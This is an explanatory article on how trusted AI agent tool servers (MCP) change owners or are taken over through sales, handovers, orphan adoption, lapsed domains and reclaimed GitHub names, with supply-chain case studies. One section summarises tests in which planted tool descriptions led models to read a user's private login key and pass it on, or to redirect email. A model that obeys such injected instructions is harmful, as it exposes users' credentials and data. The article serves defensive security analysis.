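# Ownership transfer, abandonment and takeover of trusted agent tool servers

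## What a user approves when adding a tool server

An AI agent is a language model working through software that lets it take actions such as reading files, sending email or querying a database. The model requests an action, and a separate program, the tool server, carries it out and returns the result. The common standard for connecting agents to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

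A user or organisation approves a tool server once and then keeps using it, often for months. Meanwhile, someone else can gain control of the server. Its author may sell it or give it away, a stranger may register a domain the author let lapse, or an attacker may break into the author's publishing account. The approval usually remains in force in all these cases. People who think it should not remain in force disagree about whether an approval should attach to the publisher's identity, the exact code and address, or the judgement of a registry or employer that vets servers for others.

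### How an agent uses a tool server

The client is the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editors Cursor and VS Code. When the client connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification page, uses a weather service as its example. The server offers a tool with the name `get_weather`, a one-line description of its purpose, and a schema that requires one text input, the location. The client passes this definition to the model. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool based on its description and fills in the city, and the client sends the call to the server.

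The model can choose a tool without the user naming it, although the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The list of tools may also change. A server can notify the client of a change, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then refreshes the list automatically.

A local server runs on the user's machine. The client starts it with a command, often `npx`, a utility that runs JavaScript packages by name. If the package is not already on the machine, `npx` downloads it from npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, into a cache folder and runs it from there. `npx` normally prompts the user before installing anything. npm documents an option that skips this prompt, and setup instructions for tool servers routinely include its short form, `-y`.

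A remote server runs on somebody else's machine. The client sends requests over the internet to the server's web address, called its endpoint, and the user never has a copy of the program.

### What the client stores

For a local server, the client's configuration file gains an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "weather-notes@latest"]
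    }
  }
}
```

The word `weather` is only a label; Anthropic's quickstart guide for Claude Code calls it "a name you make up". The rest is the command, which runs `npx`, skips the confirmation prompt, and fetches the latest version of the package `weather-notes`. An entry for a remote server has a `url` field instead of a command and arguments.

Neither kind of entry normally records who publishes the server. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* lists every field that the editor accepts. A local entry can hold a working folder, environment variables and sandbox rules, and a remote one can hold request headers and sign-in settings, but neither has a field for the publisher. At most, a reader can guess the publisher from the package name or the address. Catalogue records are more detailed, but much of that detail never reaches the client. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* reduces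 the record for the security company's own server, which includes a source repository, a website and a version number, to the single command that a client would run. The company's name remains only as part of the name of the software image.

Approval prompts follow the same pattern. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) set the protocol's rule that clients offering one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn of the danger, and get the user's consent before running anything. The rule does not require them to show the publisher. VS Code advises users to review the publisher before starting a server, and asks them to confirm that they trust it at the first start and again when the configuration changes. But it keeps no record of the publisher to compare with a later one.

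Some clients have stored even less. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied an approval to the entry's label alone. The researchers, from the security firm Check Point, put a harmless command in a shared project, approved it, and then replaced it with one that gave an outsider control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command every time the project opened, without asking again. Since version 1.3, released on July 29, 2025, Cursor has asked for approval again after any edit to the entry, even an added space.

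That repair deals with edits to the entry, but control of a server can change without an edit. If a stranger publishes the next release of `weather-notes`, the entry above stays the same. Li and Gao (2025) point out in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that `npx` fetches the newest release each time it runs a package with the `latest` tag. Both Anthropic and VS Code use that tag in their example entries for Playwright, a popular browser-control server.

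### What an approved server can reach

A local server runs with the permissions of the user who starts it. Model Context Protocol's beginner walkthrough installs a file-handling server whose entry lists the two folders it may use. The same page warns that the server can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. So the folder list is an instruction to the server, and a later version could ignore it. The server can normally access passwords, access keys and the network too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. VS Code offers a sandbox on macOS and Linux, but the user has to turn it on, and VS Code then approves that server's tool calls automatically.

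Confirming each tool call gives little protection against code that runs at start-up. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two malicious servers that the security firm Apiiro ran on an isolated Windows machine. The servers fetched an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after launch, and the malware was running before the agent had called any tool.

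A remote server has no such control over the machine, though it does receive whatever the agent sends it, including any access token in the entry. Like a local server, it can also influence the agent through its tool descriptions. These enter the model's context, the text it works from, and the model may treat a sentence there as an instruction. Li and Gao built a tool for adding two numbers whose description told the model to read the user's private login key first and pass it along as a "sidenote". They tried descriptions of this kind five times on each pairing of four clients with up to three models. Attacks meant to misuse the client's own tools, such as its file reader, worked every time with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between one and four times out of five with GPT-4o. Those models date from 2024 and 2025 and the runs are few, so the rates are weak evidence about current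 models. The more important finding here is that the clients forwarded new descriptions to the model without checking them.

In another of Li and Gao's tests, one tool's description changed the recipient of an email that the agent sent through a different server, even though the agent never called the malicious tool. Because users routinely combine servers, Model Context Protocol (2026) treats risk as a property of the whole session. A weather server with no access to email can still do harm through another server that has it.

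The specification tells clients to distrust a server's own labels for how its tools behave unless the server is trusted. A server that changes owners after approval keeps its trusted status.

### Who can change weather-notes

Suppose that a developer, Alice, writes the fictional `weather-notes` server from the entry above, which fetches forecasts and saves them as notes. She keeps the code in a GitHub repository and publishes the package on npm. For people who do not want to install anything, she runs a remote version at mcp.weather-notes.example on space rented from a hosting company. Her email address is at the same domain. She also lists the server in the MCP Registry, the official catalogue, as `io.github.alice/weather-notes`. The registry reserves the namespace `io.github.alice` for whoever can log in to her GitHub account. According to Model Context Protocol's description of the registry,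 it stores only descriptions and locations, while the code stays on npm or a similar service.

Seven things can therefore change what `weather-notes` does, or what people get when they look for it.

| Control point | What its holder can do alone | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Change the code, and also release it if the repository holds publishing credentials | People who run the server from source; package users only after a release |
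| GitHub account | Everything above, plus delete, rename or transfer the repository and publish in the MCP Registry as `io.github.alice` | As above, plus people who find the server through the registry |
| npm account | Publish any code as the next version, whatever the repository contains | Everyone whose entry has the `latest` tag, at the next start |
| Maintainer's email | Nothing to the server directly, but request and receive password resets for the other accounts | Nobody until a reset succeeds |
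| Domain | Point the remote address at another machine, and receive mail sent to the domain | Remote users, once the new address records spread |
| Hosting account | Replace the program behind the endpoint and read what clients send it | Remote users, at the next request |
| MCP Registry namespace | Publish a new record that leads to a different package or address | New users; existing entries stay as they are |

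The npm account gives the most direct access to local users, and the domain and hosting account give the most direct access to remote users. The repository alone may give access to few people, but its importance depends on how Alice makes her releases. In Model Context Protocol's guide to automated publishing, developers store their npm token as a secret in the repository's settings. If Alice follows it, someone who can alter her release workflow can publish to npm without her npm password.

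The control points also depend on one another. Because Alice's email address is at her own domain, a new holder of the domain can receive her password resets and use them to get into her npm account, unless npm requires a second proof of identity. If the domain lapses, its new holder could therefore change the local package, even though the package never uses the domain.

According to Model Context Protocol's publishing guide, the registry checks that a package's own files contain a matching name, so a thief who holds only the namespace cannot attach its listing to just any package. The thief would have to publish a new package containing the right name, which anyone with an npm account can do. For domain-based names, the registry also restricts the remote addresses a record may contain, according to StackOne, a company that sells agent integrations.

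Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that a remote operator can change tool descriptions at any time, whereas a local server changes only through a package update, which gives the user a chance to review it again. If the entry uses the `latest` tag, the user mostly loses that chance, because the update arrives the next time the client starts the server.

### A name, a publisher or a body of code

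A user who approves `weather-notes` might be approving a name, a publisher or specific code. The name could be the label in the entry, the package name on npm or the web address. The publisher is Alice, whom computers can identify only through her accounts, domain and cryptographic keys. The code could be the exact files of version 1.4.2.

On the day of approval, the name, publisher and code usually all identify the same server, so the user doesn't have to choose among them. Later, they change separately. If Alice fixes a bug, the code changes but the name and publisher don't. If she hands the project to Bob, the publisher changes but the name doesn't, and the code may stay the same for months. If she moves the remote version to a new domain, only the address, which serves as its name, changes. An approval by name remains valid after the first two changes, but the third, harmless change invalidates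 it.

Clients mostly approve servers by name, as the entries show, and some names identify a server less reliably than others. A server also reports its own name when it connects, but according to the specification, that name may not be unique. Users can hardly approve a remote server by its code, because the client has access only to an address, a list of tools and the replies.

### Takeover, imitation and betrayal

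A change of control occurs whenever the power to alter an approved server passes to a new holder, honest or not. It becomes a takeover if that power ends up with someone hostile. A takeover is valuable to an attacker because users have already approved the server. The users of `weather-notes`, for example, have already agreed to run it, so nobody has to persuade them again.

An imitation server starts with no approvals and has to win each one. The two servers that Apiiro tested were imitations that posed as helpers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. A user had to find one, copy it from GitHub and connect an agent to it, so the attackers worked to make the servers easy to find. According to The Hacker News, one of their repositories came up first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run, and 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects looked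 like products of an account farm. The attackers did not take over a trusted server. Li and Gao list both takeovers, through leaked credentials or reclaimed account names, and imitations, through lookalike names, among the ways hostile servers enter registries.

In a betrayal, the original publisher turns hostile. The best-known case among tool servers is the npm package postmark-mcp, whose publisher put out a series of clean releases and then added a line that copied users' outgoing email to an outside address. The same person held every account and password throughout, so checking the publisher's identity would not have revealed a problem.

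Whether a case is a betrayal or a takeover depends on who controlled the server when the harm began. If Alice sells `weather-notes` and the buyer adds spyware a year later, that is a takeover, even though the sale was open and Alice acted in good faith.

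## How control passes by gift, sale or adoption

A maintainer, the person who looks after a software project, can give it to a volunteer, sell it, or abandon it, which lets a stranger adopt it. None of these transfers requires a break-in, and most are honest.

Suppose Alice has no more time for `weather-notes` and Bob offers to take over. She has to transfer the server in parts, because no single account controls all of it. On npm, Alice adds Bob as an owner of the package. npm gives every owner the same powers, so Bob can now publish new versions and remove Alice. On GitHub, she transfers the repository to Bob's account, and GitHub redirects visitors from the old address. The domain and the hosting are separate contracts with other companies, and she may keep them or forget about them. She cannot transfer the registry namespace `io.github.alice`, because it belongs to her GitHub login. Bob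 would have to list the server again under his own name, and Alice's old listing would still direct people to a package that he now controls.

Neither npm nor GitHub makes Alice find out who Bob is, and neither makes her tell her users. Their configuration entries stay the same.

### Gifts to volunteers

In 2018 Dominic Tarr gave event-stream, a popular JavaScript package for handling streams of data, to someone using the name right9ctrl, who had offered to maintain it. Tarr had written the package years earlier, no longer used it and earned nothing from it. *The event-stream vulnerability*, by the cloud software foundation CNCF's security group, TAG Security, describes a series of useful contributions that won Tarr's trust. Tarr's own explanation was "he emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module". Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the account.

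According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, on September 9 (September 4 according to CNCF TAG Security). The first version of flatmap-stream was harmless. A version published in October contained encrypted code that unlocked only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it stole the keys of accounts with large balances. New installs of event-stream automatically used small updates to flatmap-stream, so they included the malicious code even though event-stream's own version had not changed.

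A developer tracing a warning about an outdated encryption function found the code in November. npm's security team heard of it on November 26, removed both malicious releases and took ownership of event-stream. Tarr could not have repaired the package himself because he no longer had the right to publish it. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times* gives the download count for the two and a half months involved. That number overstates the harm because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, flatmap-stream was clean for the first few weeks, and the code attacked only one application.

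A more cautious maintainer might have asked right9ctrl to work on the project for a year first, but the attacker who took over xz would have met that requirement. xz is a compression tool found on nearly every Linux system, and one developer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for most of its life. An account called Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. In the spring and early summer of 2022, other accounts, including Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. The complaining accounts had almost no other presence online, which is the main reason to think they belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan.

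By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and that March the account published its first release. In February 2024 the account published version 5.6.0, which contained a back door. The back door let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard remote login service. The code that activated it was in the release files but not in the public repository, so someone reading the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on March 29. By then, the version had reached mainly the test editions of Linux distributions.

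Collin kept his own access to xz and shared the power to release it with Jia Tan, which was enough for an attacker. A trial period would not have helped, since Jia Tan had done more than two years of real work before the back door appeared. Few tool servers are valuable enough to an attacker to justify that much effort, so their maintainers are probably more likely to get an email like the one Tarr got.

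### Sales

The owner of a free software project can still sell it, because the buyer gets its name, address and users. Browser extensions are the closest precedent for tool servers because a user installs an extension once and the browser then updates it automatically.

In June 2020, Dean Oemcke sold The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension he had developed to save memory by putting idle tabs to sleep, to a buyer he did not name. It had more than two million users. He announced the new maintainer on the project's GitHub page, which people who had installed the extension from the Chrome Web Store had little reason to visit. In October the new owner published version 7.1.8 in the store without putting the matching code on GitHub. Users who inspected it found that it loaded and ran scripts from an outside server, apparently for tracking and advertising fraud. Microsoft removed the extension from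 its own store in November, and the owner then published a version without the scripts. Google removed the extension on February 4, 2021, and disabled installed copies.

The best-documented sale of a tool server, that of Unity MCP, was made openly. Unity MCP lets an agent operate the editor of Unity, a widely used system for making video games. Justin Barnett created it in early 2025, and within months its GitHub repository had about 3,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Coplay, a startup that sells an AI assistant for Unity, bought it that summer.

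Coplay bought Barnett's `unity-mcp` repository partly for "distribution: being the name behind the project", its co-founder van der Westhuizen writes in *Lessons learned from buying an open source repo*. The licence already let anyone use and copy the code. The repository moved from Barnett's GitHub account to Coplay's and kept its stars, its watchers and its link to other developers' copies. Barnett joined the company and agreed not to create another repository called `unity-mcp` under his own account, because a new one could break the redirect from the old address. The purchase roughly doubled installations of Coplay's own product.

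Coplay had planned to transfer the project at the same time as its press announcement but transferred it earlier. The press release is dated August 5, 2025, and the company did not update the project's README, the introductory page on GitHub, until August 8. For at least three days, people who followed an old link to the project reached a repository that had changed owners, with no notice of the change on its front page.

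The public wording was also softer than the later account. In the press release, Coplay (2025) described itself as the project's new official maintainer. In *Coplay and Open-source Unity MCP Join Forces!*, van der Westhuizen told users that the company was a steward and sponsor and promised to maintain the project regularly and keep it open source indefinitely, but did not mention a purchase. Coplay had consulted the project's other maintainers before making changes, but at least one developer who used Unity MCP and had made a copy to improve it did not notice that the project had a new owner.

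After becoming the owner, Coplay added code that sends the company a record of which tools the agent calls, how long each call takes and whether it succeeds, along with the Unity version and shortened error messages. According to the documentation, the code does not collect source code, file names or project names. The reporting is on by default, but users can turn it off with a setting. Coplay explained this in the README, and many developer tools collect similar data. Still, the server had no such reporting when Barnett's users approved it, and they had to read the project's pages to learn of the change.

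Control changed again on March 16, 2026, when Ramen, which makes an AI assistant called Aura, announced that it had bought Coplay. The announcement from Coplay (2026) lists Unity MCP, by then at 7,000 stars, as part of the deal. This time the repository stayed in the same GitHub account, but the company behind the account had a new owner. Two months later, Coplay (2026) assured users that Unity MCP would stay free and open source, and that those who were content did not need to change anything.

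Glama's *Unity MCP Server* (2026), a catalogue page that reproduces the README, shows that in October Aura maintained the project, but the installation address still contained the account name CoplayDev. That address points to the main branch, which holds the developers' latest work, although the README also shows how to choose a fixed release. Someone who watched only the account name would have noticed the 2025 sale but not the 2026 one.

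There appears to be no public record of a tool server that someone bought and then turned against its users. The best-known hostile case, postmark-mcp, involved no sale. This is weak reassurance, because the protocol is only two years old, a buyer and seller can keep a deal private, and a hostile buyer has reason to wait before acting, as the buyer of the Great Suspender browser extension did.

### Adoption of orphaned projects

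A seller or donor chooses the next holder, but some software collections let a stranger take over an abandoned project without being chosen by the previous holder. One of them is the Arch User Repository (AUR), a collection of scripts that users of the Linux distribution Arch write for one another. Each script builds and installs a program that Arch's official repositories do not supply. Arch warns users that nobody vets the collection.

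An AUR package becomes an orphan when its maintainer gives it up, or when somebody requests its release and the maintainer does not answer for two weeks. Anyone with an account can then take it over by clicking a button and publish an update without review. This is meant to keep packages maintained with little work. Arch Linux's *AUR orphan request automation* proposes granting uncontested requests automatically, because requests often sat unattended when volunteers had to wait 14 days before accepting each one.

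On June 11, 2026, an attacker began adopting orphaned packages in bulk. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 400 hijacked packages that week, all of which kept their old names and histories. The attacker added a few lines to each package's scripts. In one early version, these lines used npm to install three well-known packages and a malicious one, atomic-lockfile, which installed a credential stealer, a program that collects developers' passwords and access keys. With administrator rights, the stealer could also load a rootkit, which hides malware from the machine's owner.

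Former contributors were among the first to notice, because the AUR still emailed them about changes and they knew enough about the packages to see that something was wrong. One of them, darthvader (2026), listed eight packages in the Arch forum thread *multiple malicious AUR updates* and reported that new accounts with random names had taken them over. In the same thread, another member recognised `snapd-git`, which they had orphaned years before. A newly created account had adopted it and immediately published a malicious update.

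The attacker kept changing methods during the clean-up. Arch's staff wrote a filter for the suspicious lines, and volunteers searched a public copy of the AUR. The attacker replaced npm with Bun, another program that installs JavaScript packages, and switched to a new malicious package after npm blocked the first. It's FOSS's *Arch Linux Pulls the Plug on New AUR Registrations After Malware Flood* reports that one volunteer's search for the new package found more than 850 infected AUR packages, and that Arch's list soon passed 1,500. In a later batch, the attacker split the word "bun" into separately quoted letters, which a simple text search would miss. Nicolas Boichat found another, more heavily disguised batch with the help of Gemma, a small AI model running on a local machine.

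Arch's staff removed the malicious changes from the packages' histories. This limited the spread, but it also removed users' easiest way to check whether they had installed an infected version. Several asked on the forum for a list of affected packages and the hours when each had been dangerous.

In its June 12 notice, *Active AUR malicious packages incident*, Arch Linux told users to review every change to a package's scripts before updating and warned of disruption to new accounts, updates and adoptions. By June 15 it had disabled new registrations. it-daily's *Third wave of attacks on the AUR* reports that more than 1,900 packages were removed and that registration reopened on July 13. Malicious adoptions then resumed, with new accounts replacing those Arch banned. On July 30 Arch disabled adoption, according to FOSS Force (2026), which cited a mailing-list post by Robin Candau, an Arch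 package maintainer.

The later measures also affected honest maintainers. Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* reported that existing maintainers could keep working. A few days later, however, the AUR was rejecting updates from ordinary contributors while Arch staff could still publish, according to posts in *Persistent AUR SSH maintenance error*, a forum thread started by ViGA-FR (2026). One contributor reported on August 11 that updates worked again.

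In June, Iyán Méndez Veiga had proposed a milder rule in a mailing-list discussion, Arch Linux's *Proposal* (2026). An account would have to be at least seven days old before it could adopt a package. Méndez Veiga conceded that a patient attacker would wait, so the rule would not have stopped someone as patient as Jia Tan. It might have slowed this attacker, who depended on replacing banned accounts quickly.

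npm and PyPI, the main store of Python code, have no pool of orphans that a stranger can adopt with a button, so nobody could repeat the AUR attack on tool servers there in the same form. An attacker would have to win over maintainers one at a time, as right9ctrl did, or find another way in.

### What handovers save

Many projects would end without handovers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou, Valente and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that all the core developers had left 315 of them (16 percent). New core developers revived 128 of these (41 percent), while the other 187 attracted no new core developers. In 86 percent of the revivals, or about 110 projects, a single newcomer revived the project.

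When the researchers asked the rescuers why they had stepped in, the most common reason was that they used the project themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and trouble getting permission to change the repository, since the people who could grant it had gone. Stricter rules on handovers would make that permission even harder to get.

An abandoned tool server is also risky, because nobody fixes its security flaws or updates it when the protocol changes. Unity MCP, by contrast, had five releases between July and October 2026, more than a year after its creator sold it. A newcomer can always copy an abandoned server's code and publish it under another name. The advantage is that every user must then approve the new server, but users who never hear of the copy stay with the old server and its flaws.

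The study measured whether development resumed, not whether the newcomers were honest, so it does not estimate how often a handover ends in a takeover. It also covered popular projects, while many tool servers are small and obscure and may be less likely to attract a rescuer. The typical rescuer in the study is one person, new to the core team, who asks for access to a project that its developers have left. Tarr received the same request from right9ctrl. A maintainer who wants to leave has little time or reason to investigate the person asking.

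## How abandoned accounts, repositories and domains are reclaimed

A maintainer can also leave without choosing a successor. When Alice loses interest in `weather-notes`, she might delete her GitHub account, rename it, or stop paying for the domain. Any of these frees a name that other people's software still uses. The next person to register the name receives requests meant for Alice, without needing her password or permission.

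### Deleted accounts

When Alice deletes her account, GitHub removes her repositories and keeps the name `alice` out of use for 90 days, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*. After that, anyone can register the name and create a new repository called `weather-notes`. Old links to `github.com/alice/weather-notes` then lead to the new owner's code.

The stranger's account starts empty, without the publishing credentials that Alice kept in her repository's settings, so the stranger cannot use it to release a new version on npm. People whose entry runs `weather-notes@latest` keep getting Alice's last release. The people at risk are newcomers who follow a link from a catalogue and users whose client installs the server straight from the GitHub address. A client that fetches the code from GitHub at every start would fail for at least three months and then work again, and its user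 would have little reason to suspect that somebody else wrote the code.

A stranger who registers Alice's old GitHub account name may also be able to publish under `io.github.alice` in the MCP Registry. That namespace comes from the account name, so the stranger could use it unless the registry also compares the permanent number that GitHub gives each account.

GitHub protects some repositories beyond the 90 days. It permanently retires the combination of owner name and repository name if, in the week before the deletion, people cloned the repository (copied it with Git) more than 100 times or used it more than 100 times in GitHub Actions, the site's automation service. It does the same for an action listed on GitHub's Marketplace. A stranger can still register `alice`, but trying to recreate a retired repository produces an error message that the repository "has been retired and cannot be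 reused," according to GitHub's *Username reference*.

This rule can miss widely used tool servers because it counts repository clones, not npm downloads. A package with thousands of users can have a repository that almost nobody clones. The count also covers only one week, and a project has often lost most of its visitors by the time its author is about to delete it. Container images, which are ready-to-run packages that some tool servers use, have a separate threshold of 5,000 downloads.

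In May 2022, an attacker took over PhPass, a package for the programming language PHP, after the owner's account had been deleted. The software security company Synopsys reports that the attacker registered the old account name and replaced the existing versions of the package with malicious ones. These sent users' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys, to an outside address. Packagist, the PHP catalogue that listed the package, then redirected downloads to a clean copy.

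Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, can keep attackers out of an account only while the account exists. Synopsys suggests that it should keep them out of expired and deleted accounts, but somebody who registers a deleted name creates a new account and sets up their own second factor.

### Renamed accounts

If Alice renames her account from `alice` to `alice-maps`, her repositories move with it. GitHub redirects visitors from the old addresses, so users have no reason to change their entries. But anyone can then claim the name `alice`, and GitHub's *Username changes* mentions no waiting period.

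The redirect lasts only until somebody takes the old name and creates a repository called `weather-notes` under it. GitHub then points the old address to the new repository, so a client that installs from it receives the stranger's code instead of Alice's. The user sees no outage in between, unlike when an author deletes the account.

GitHub warns developers about this and advises them to update their own repository addresses after a rename. Alice can do this on her own computer, but she cannot edit strangers' configuration files. The retirement rule also applies to renamed accounts, with the same thresholds counted over the week before the rename. If `weather-notes` only becomes popular a year later, the rule will not protect the old name, even if early tutorials still give the old address.

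Moving a single repository to another account creates the same kind of redirect. Justin Barnett promised Coplay that he would not create another `unity-mcp`, but that promise binds only him. If he ever gave up his account name and a stranger registered it, only GitHub's retirement rule could stop the stranger from creating a new `unity-mcp` there.

### How many listings are exposed

Li and Gao produced the main count of reclaimable tool servers, using 67,057 server listings they collected from six registries in late June and early July 2025. Two registries, npm and Smithery, store server files themselves. The other four mostly link to code elsewhere, and more than 99 percent of their 52,539 listings pointed to GitHub.

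The researchers requested each link in these four registries and counted it as dead if it returned a 404 ("not found") error. They then used GitHub's public API to check whether the account named in each dead link still existed. They took a second 404 to mean that the owner had deleted the account and that anyone could register the name. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 met this condition. The other 1,167 belonged to accounts that still existed, so a stranger could not take them over this way.

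Li and Gao also looked for working links that redirected from an old account name, and ran the same check on those names. They found 304 more listings that an attacker could apparently take over.

| Registry | Dead link, account name apparently free | Working redirect, old name apparently free | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 111 | 98 | 209 |
| MCP Store | 5 | 155 | 160 |
| MCP Market | 95 | 50 | 145 |
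| Pulse MCP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 212 | 304 | 516 |

Together these make up about 1 percent of the listings in the four registries. The redirects are probably more serious, because people can still install those servers and have no visible reason to stop. In 139 cases the developer had resubmitted the server under the new account name. The registry then showed two listings with the same name, and the older one still depended on the redirect.

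"Account not found" does not always mean that the name is available. Nobody can register a name during the 90 days after its account is deleted, and GitHub withholds some names for other reasons. In the GitHub discussion thread *Username unavailable*, a user describes a name that GitHub will not release even though its page returns 404, and a reply suggests that somebody may have flagged or reported the account. Even when the account name is free, GitHub may have retired the repository name that the attacker needs. Li and Gao did not try to register any of the names, so their totals probably include some that an attacker could not have used.

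The test would also miss a takeover that had already happened. If somebody had registered a deleted account's name, GitHub would report that the user exists, and the test would count the listing as safe. The study therefore measures only opportunities for takeover.

The 516 listings also represent fewer than 516 separate servers. Li and Gao added up the results registry by registry, and they note that some links lead to the same repository. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that 41.9 percent of the projects they collected appeared in more than one of six catalogues. If no registry listed the same server twice, the 212 listings with dead links would represent between 111 and 212 different servers, and the 304 redirects between 155 and 304. Repeats within a registry would lower both ranges.

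Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, ran a stricter test on agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task. Skills are not tool servers, but several skill marketplaces also link to GitHub instead of storing copies. The researchers registered the freed account names, then typed each old repository name into GitHub's form for new repositories without submitting it. This let them see whether GitHub would allow the name while leaving any redirect intact. They kept the accounts so that nobody else could use them.

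Researchers found seven repositories that an attacker could have recreated, and 121 skills in two marketplaces depended on them. One of the repositories had 159 stars, so the retirement rule had missed at least one project with a modest following. In the marketplace that publishes download figures, half of the affected skills had 25 downloads or fewer, but the most popular had 2,032.

Registering a GitHub account requires manual work, so Holzbauer and colleagues tested only repositories with at least five stars. They do not report what share of the names that passed the simpler "not found" check then failed theirs, which would have shown how far to discount Li and Gao's totals. The result from Holzbauer and colleagues does confirm that GitHub's safeguards leave gaps, and that whoever holds one account name can control many listings.

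### What the buyer of a lapsed domain gets

Domains are rented, and a holder who stops paying loses the domain. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the usual sequence. After the expiry date, the holder has a grace period of up to 45 days to renew at the normal price. A 30-day redemption period follows, in which the holder can still recover the domain for a fee of roughly $70 to $200 or more. Five days after that period ends, anyone can register the domain. The whole process therefore takes 35 to 80 days, and the remote server will usually stop responding during that time.

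Many buyers wait for domains to reach that point. SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026) summarises research by the network security company Infoblox, which counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day, nearly one in five new domains. One criminal group spent more than $7 million on over 10,000 expired domains, or roughly $700 each. The buyers want the visitors and good reputation that a domain keeps from its earlier use. The article describes illegal streaming, scams and malware, but does not mention tool servers.

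Suppose a stranger buys weather-notes.example. The new owner can point mcp.weather-notes.example at their own machine, and every client with that address in its entry will connect there. The client checks that the connection is encrypted and that the machine has a valid certificate for the address. But the new owner can get a certificate within minutes, because certificate authorities issue ordinary ones to anyone who can show control of a domain, for instance by placing a file on its web server. The certificate confirms that the machine belongs to whoever controls the domain now, and the client has no record that Alice used to control it.

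The buyer can also receive Alice's mail, including password resets for npm, GitHub and the hosting company. Unless she had turned on two-factor authentication for those accounts, the buyer can use the resets to take over the local version too.

In the MCP Registry, a domain's owner can claim the matching namespace by proving ownership with a DNS record (an entry in the domain's public settings) or a web check. *Remote verification*, by registry developer domdomegg (2025), proposed both methods. Alice listed her server under her GitHub name, so the buyer could not edit her record this way. But they could publish a second listing under the domain's name, which might well look more official than hers.

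### Which credentials the client sends

The new owner of the endpoint also receives whatever the client uses to identify its user. Under the Model Context Protocol's sign-in rules, a client obtains an access token, a string of characters that stands in for a password, and must send it with every request, even within a single session. The client names the server's address when it asks for the token, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, describes the token as short-lived and valid only for that server.

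These limits work well against a different server that tries to reuse the token, but the client can still send the token to the buyer of the domain because the address hasn't changed. If Alice has shut everything down, the token may be useless. If she still runs the service at another address and accepts old tokens there, the buyer could read a user's saved notes until the token expires.

Fixed keys are more valuable to a domain's buyer. The protocol makes sign-in optional, and many remote servers instead use a key that users paste into the request headers in their configuration entry. The client sends those headers to whatever server is at that address. If the key belongs to an outside service, such as a paid weather provider or a company database, the buyer can use it there directly. The key typically works for months, until the user or the provider cancels it.

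The buyer could also reject the existing token and request broader permissions than Alice did. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a server's reply list the permissions a client should request at sign-in. The user would normally have to agree on a sign-in page, which makes the attempt visible, but the request would appear to come from a familiar server.

Under the Model Context Protocol, local servers should take credentials from environment variables, which are what the PhPass attacker collected. Buying the domain does not by itself expose these variables. But if the buyer uses a password reset to publish a new npm version, that version can read them as soon as the client starts it.

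Nobody appears to have published a count of lapsed domains among tool-server endpoints. Li and Gao checked links to server code, nearly all of it on GitHub, but did not examine who held the domains of remote servers. The MCP Registry publishes the addresses of remote servers, so a researcher could compare their domains with public registration records. The size of this risk for tool servers is still unknown, although the method is well established.

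### The ctx takeover

The clearest example is ctx, a small Python package whose author published its only release on PyPI in 2014. The author's email address used a private domain, which later expired. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* reconstructs the May 2022 takeover from PyPI's logs and the domain's registration record.

Someone tried to reset the account's password on May 10. Someone registered the expired domain at 18:40 UTC on May 14. A password reset succeeded 12 minutes later, and the attacker uploaded the first malicious version at 19:18. The account had no second factor, so the attacker needed only control of the email address. To PyPI, the reset looked like one from any owner who had forgotten a password.

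The malicious code ran whenever a program created a `Ctx` object, the package's main feature. It sent the values of all environment variables to the same outside web application that the altered PhPass used. This suggests that a single attacker took over both packages in the same month, ctx through a lapsed domain and PhPass through a deleted account.

On May 21 the attacker removed the original release and uploaded more malicious files, some with version numbers that resembled the original's. Several people reported the takeover on May 24. The attacker had held the package for ten days when PyPI's administrators deleted the project, froze the account and blocked anyone from registering the name again without their approval.

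Synopsys estimates more than 27,000 malicious downloads. Python Security gives the same estimate but attributes most of the increase over normal traffic to mirrors, which are servers that automatically copy everything on PyPI. The package had about 1,600 downloads a day before the attack, and requests from installation programs did not rise. The number of people who lost credentials is unknown and probably far smaller than 27,000.

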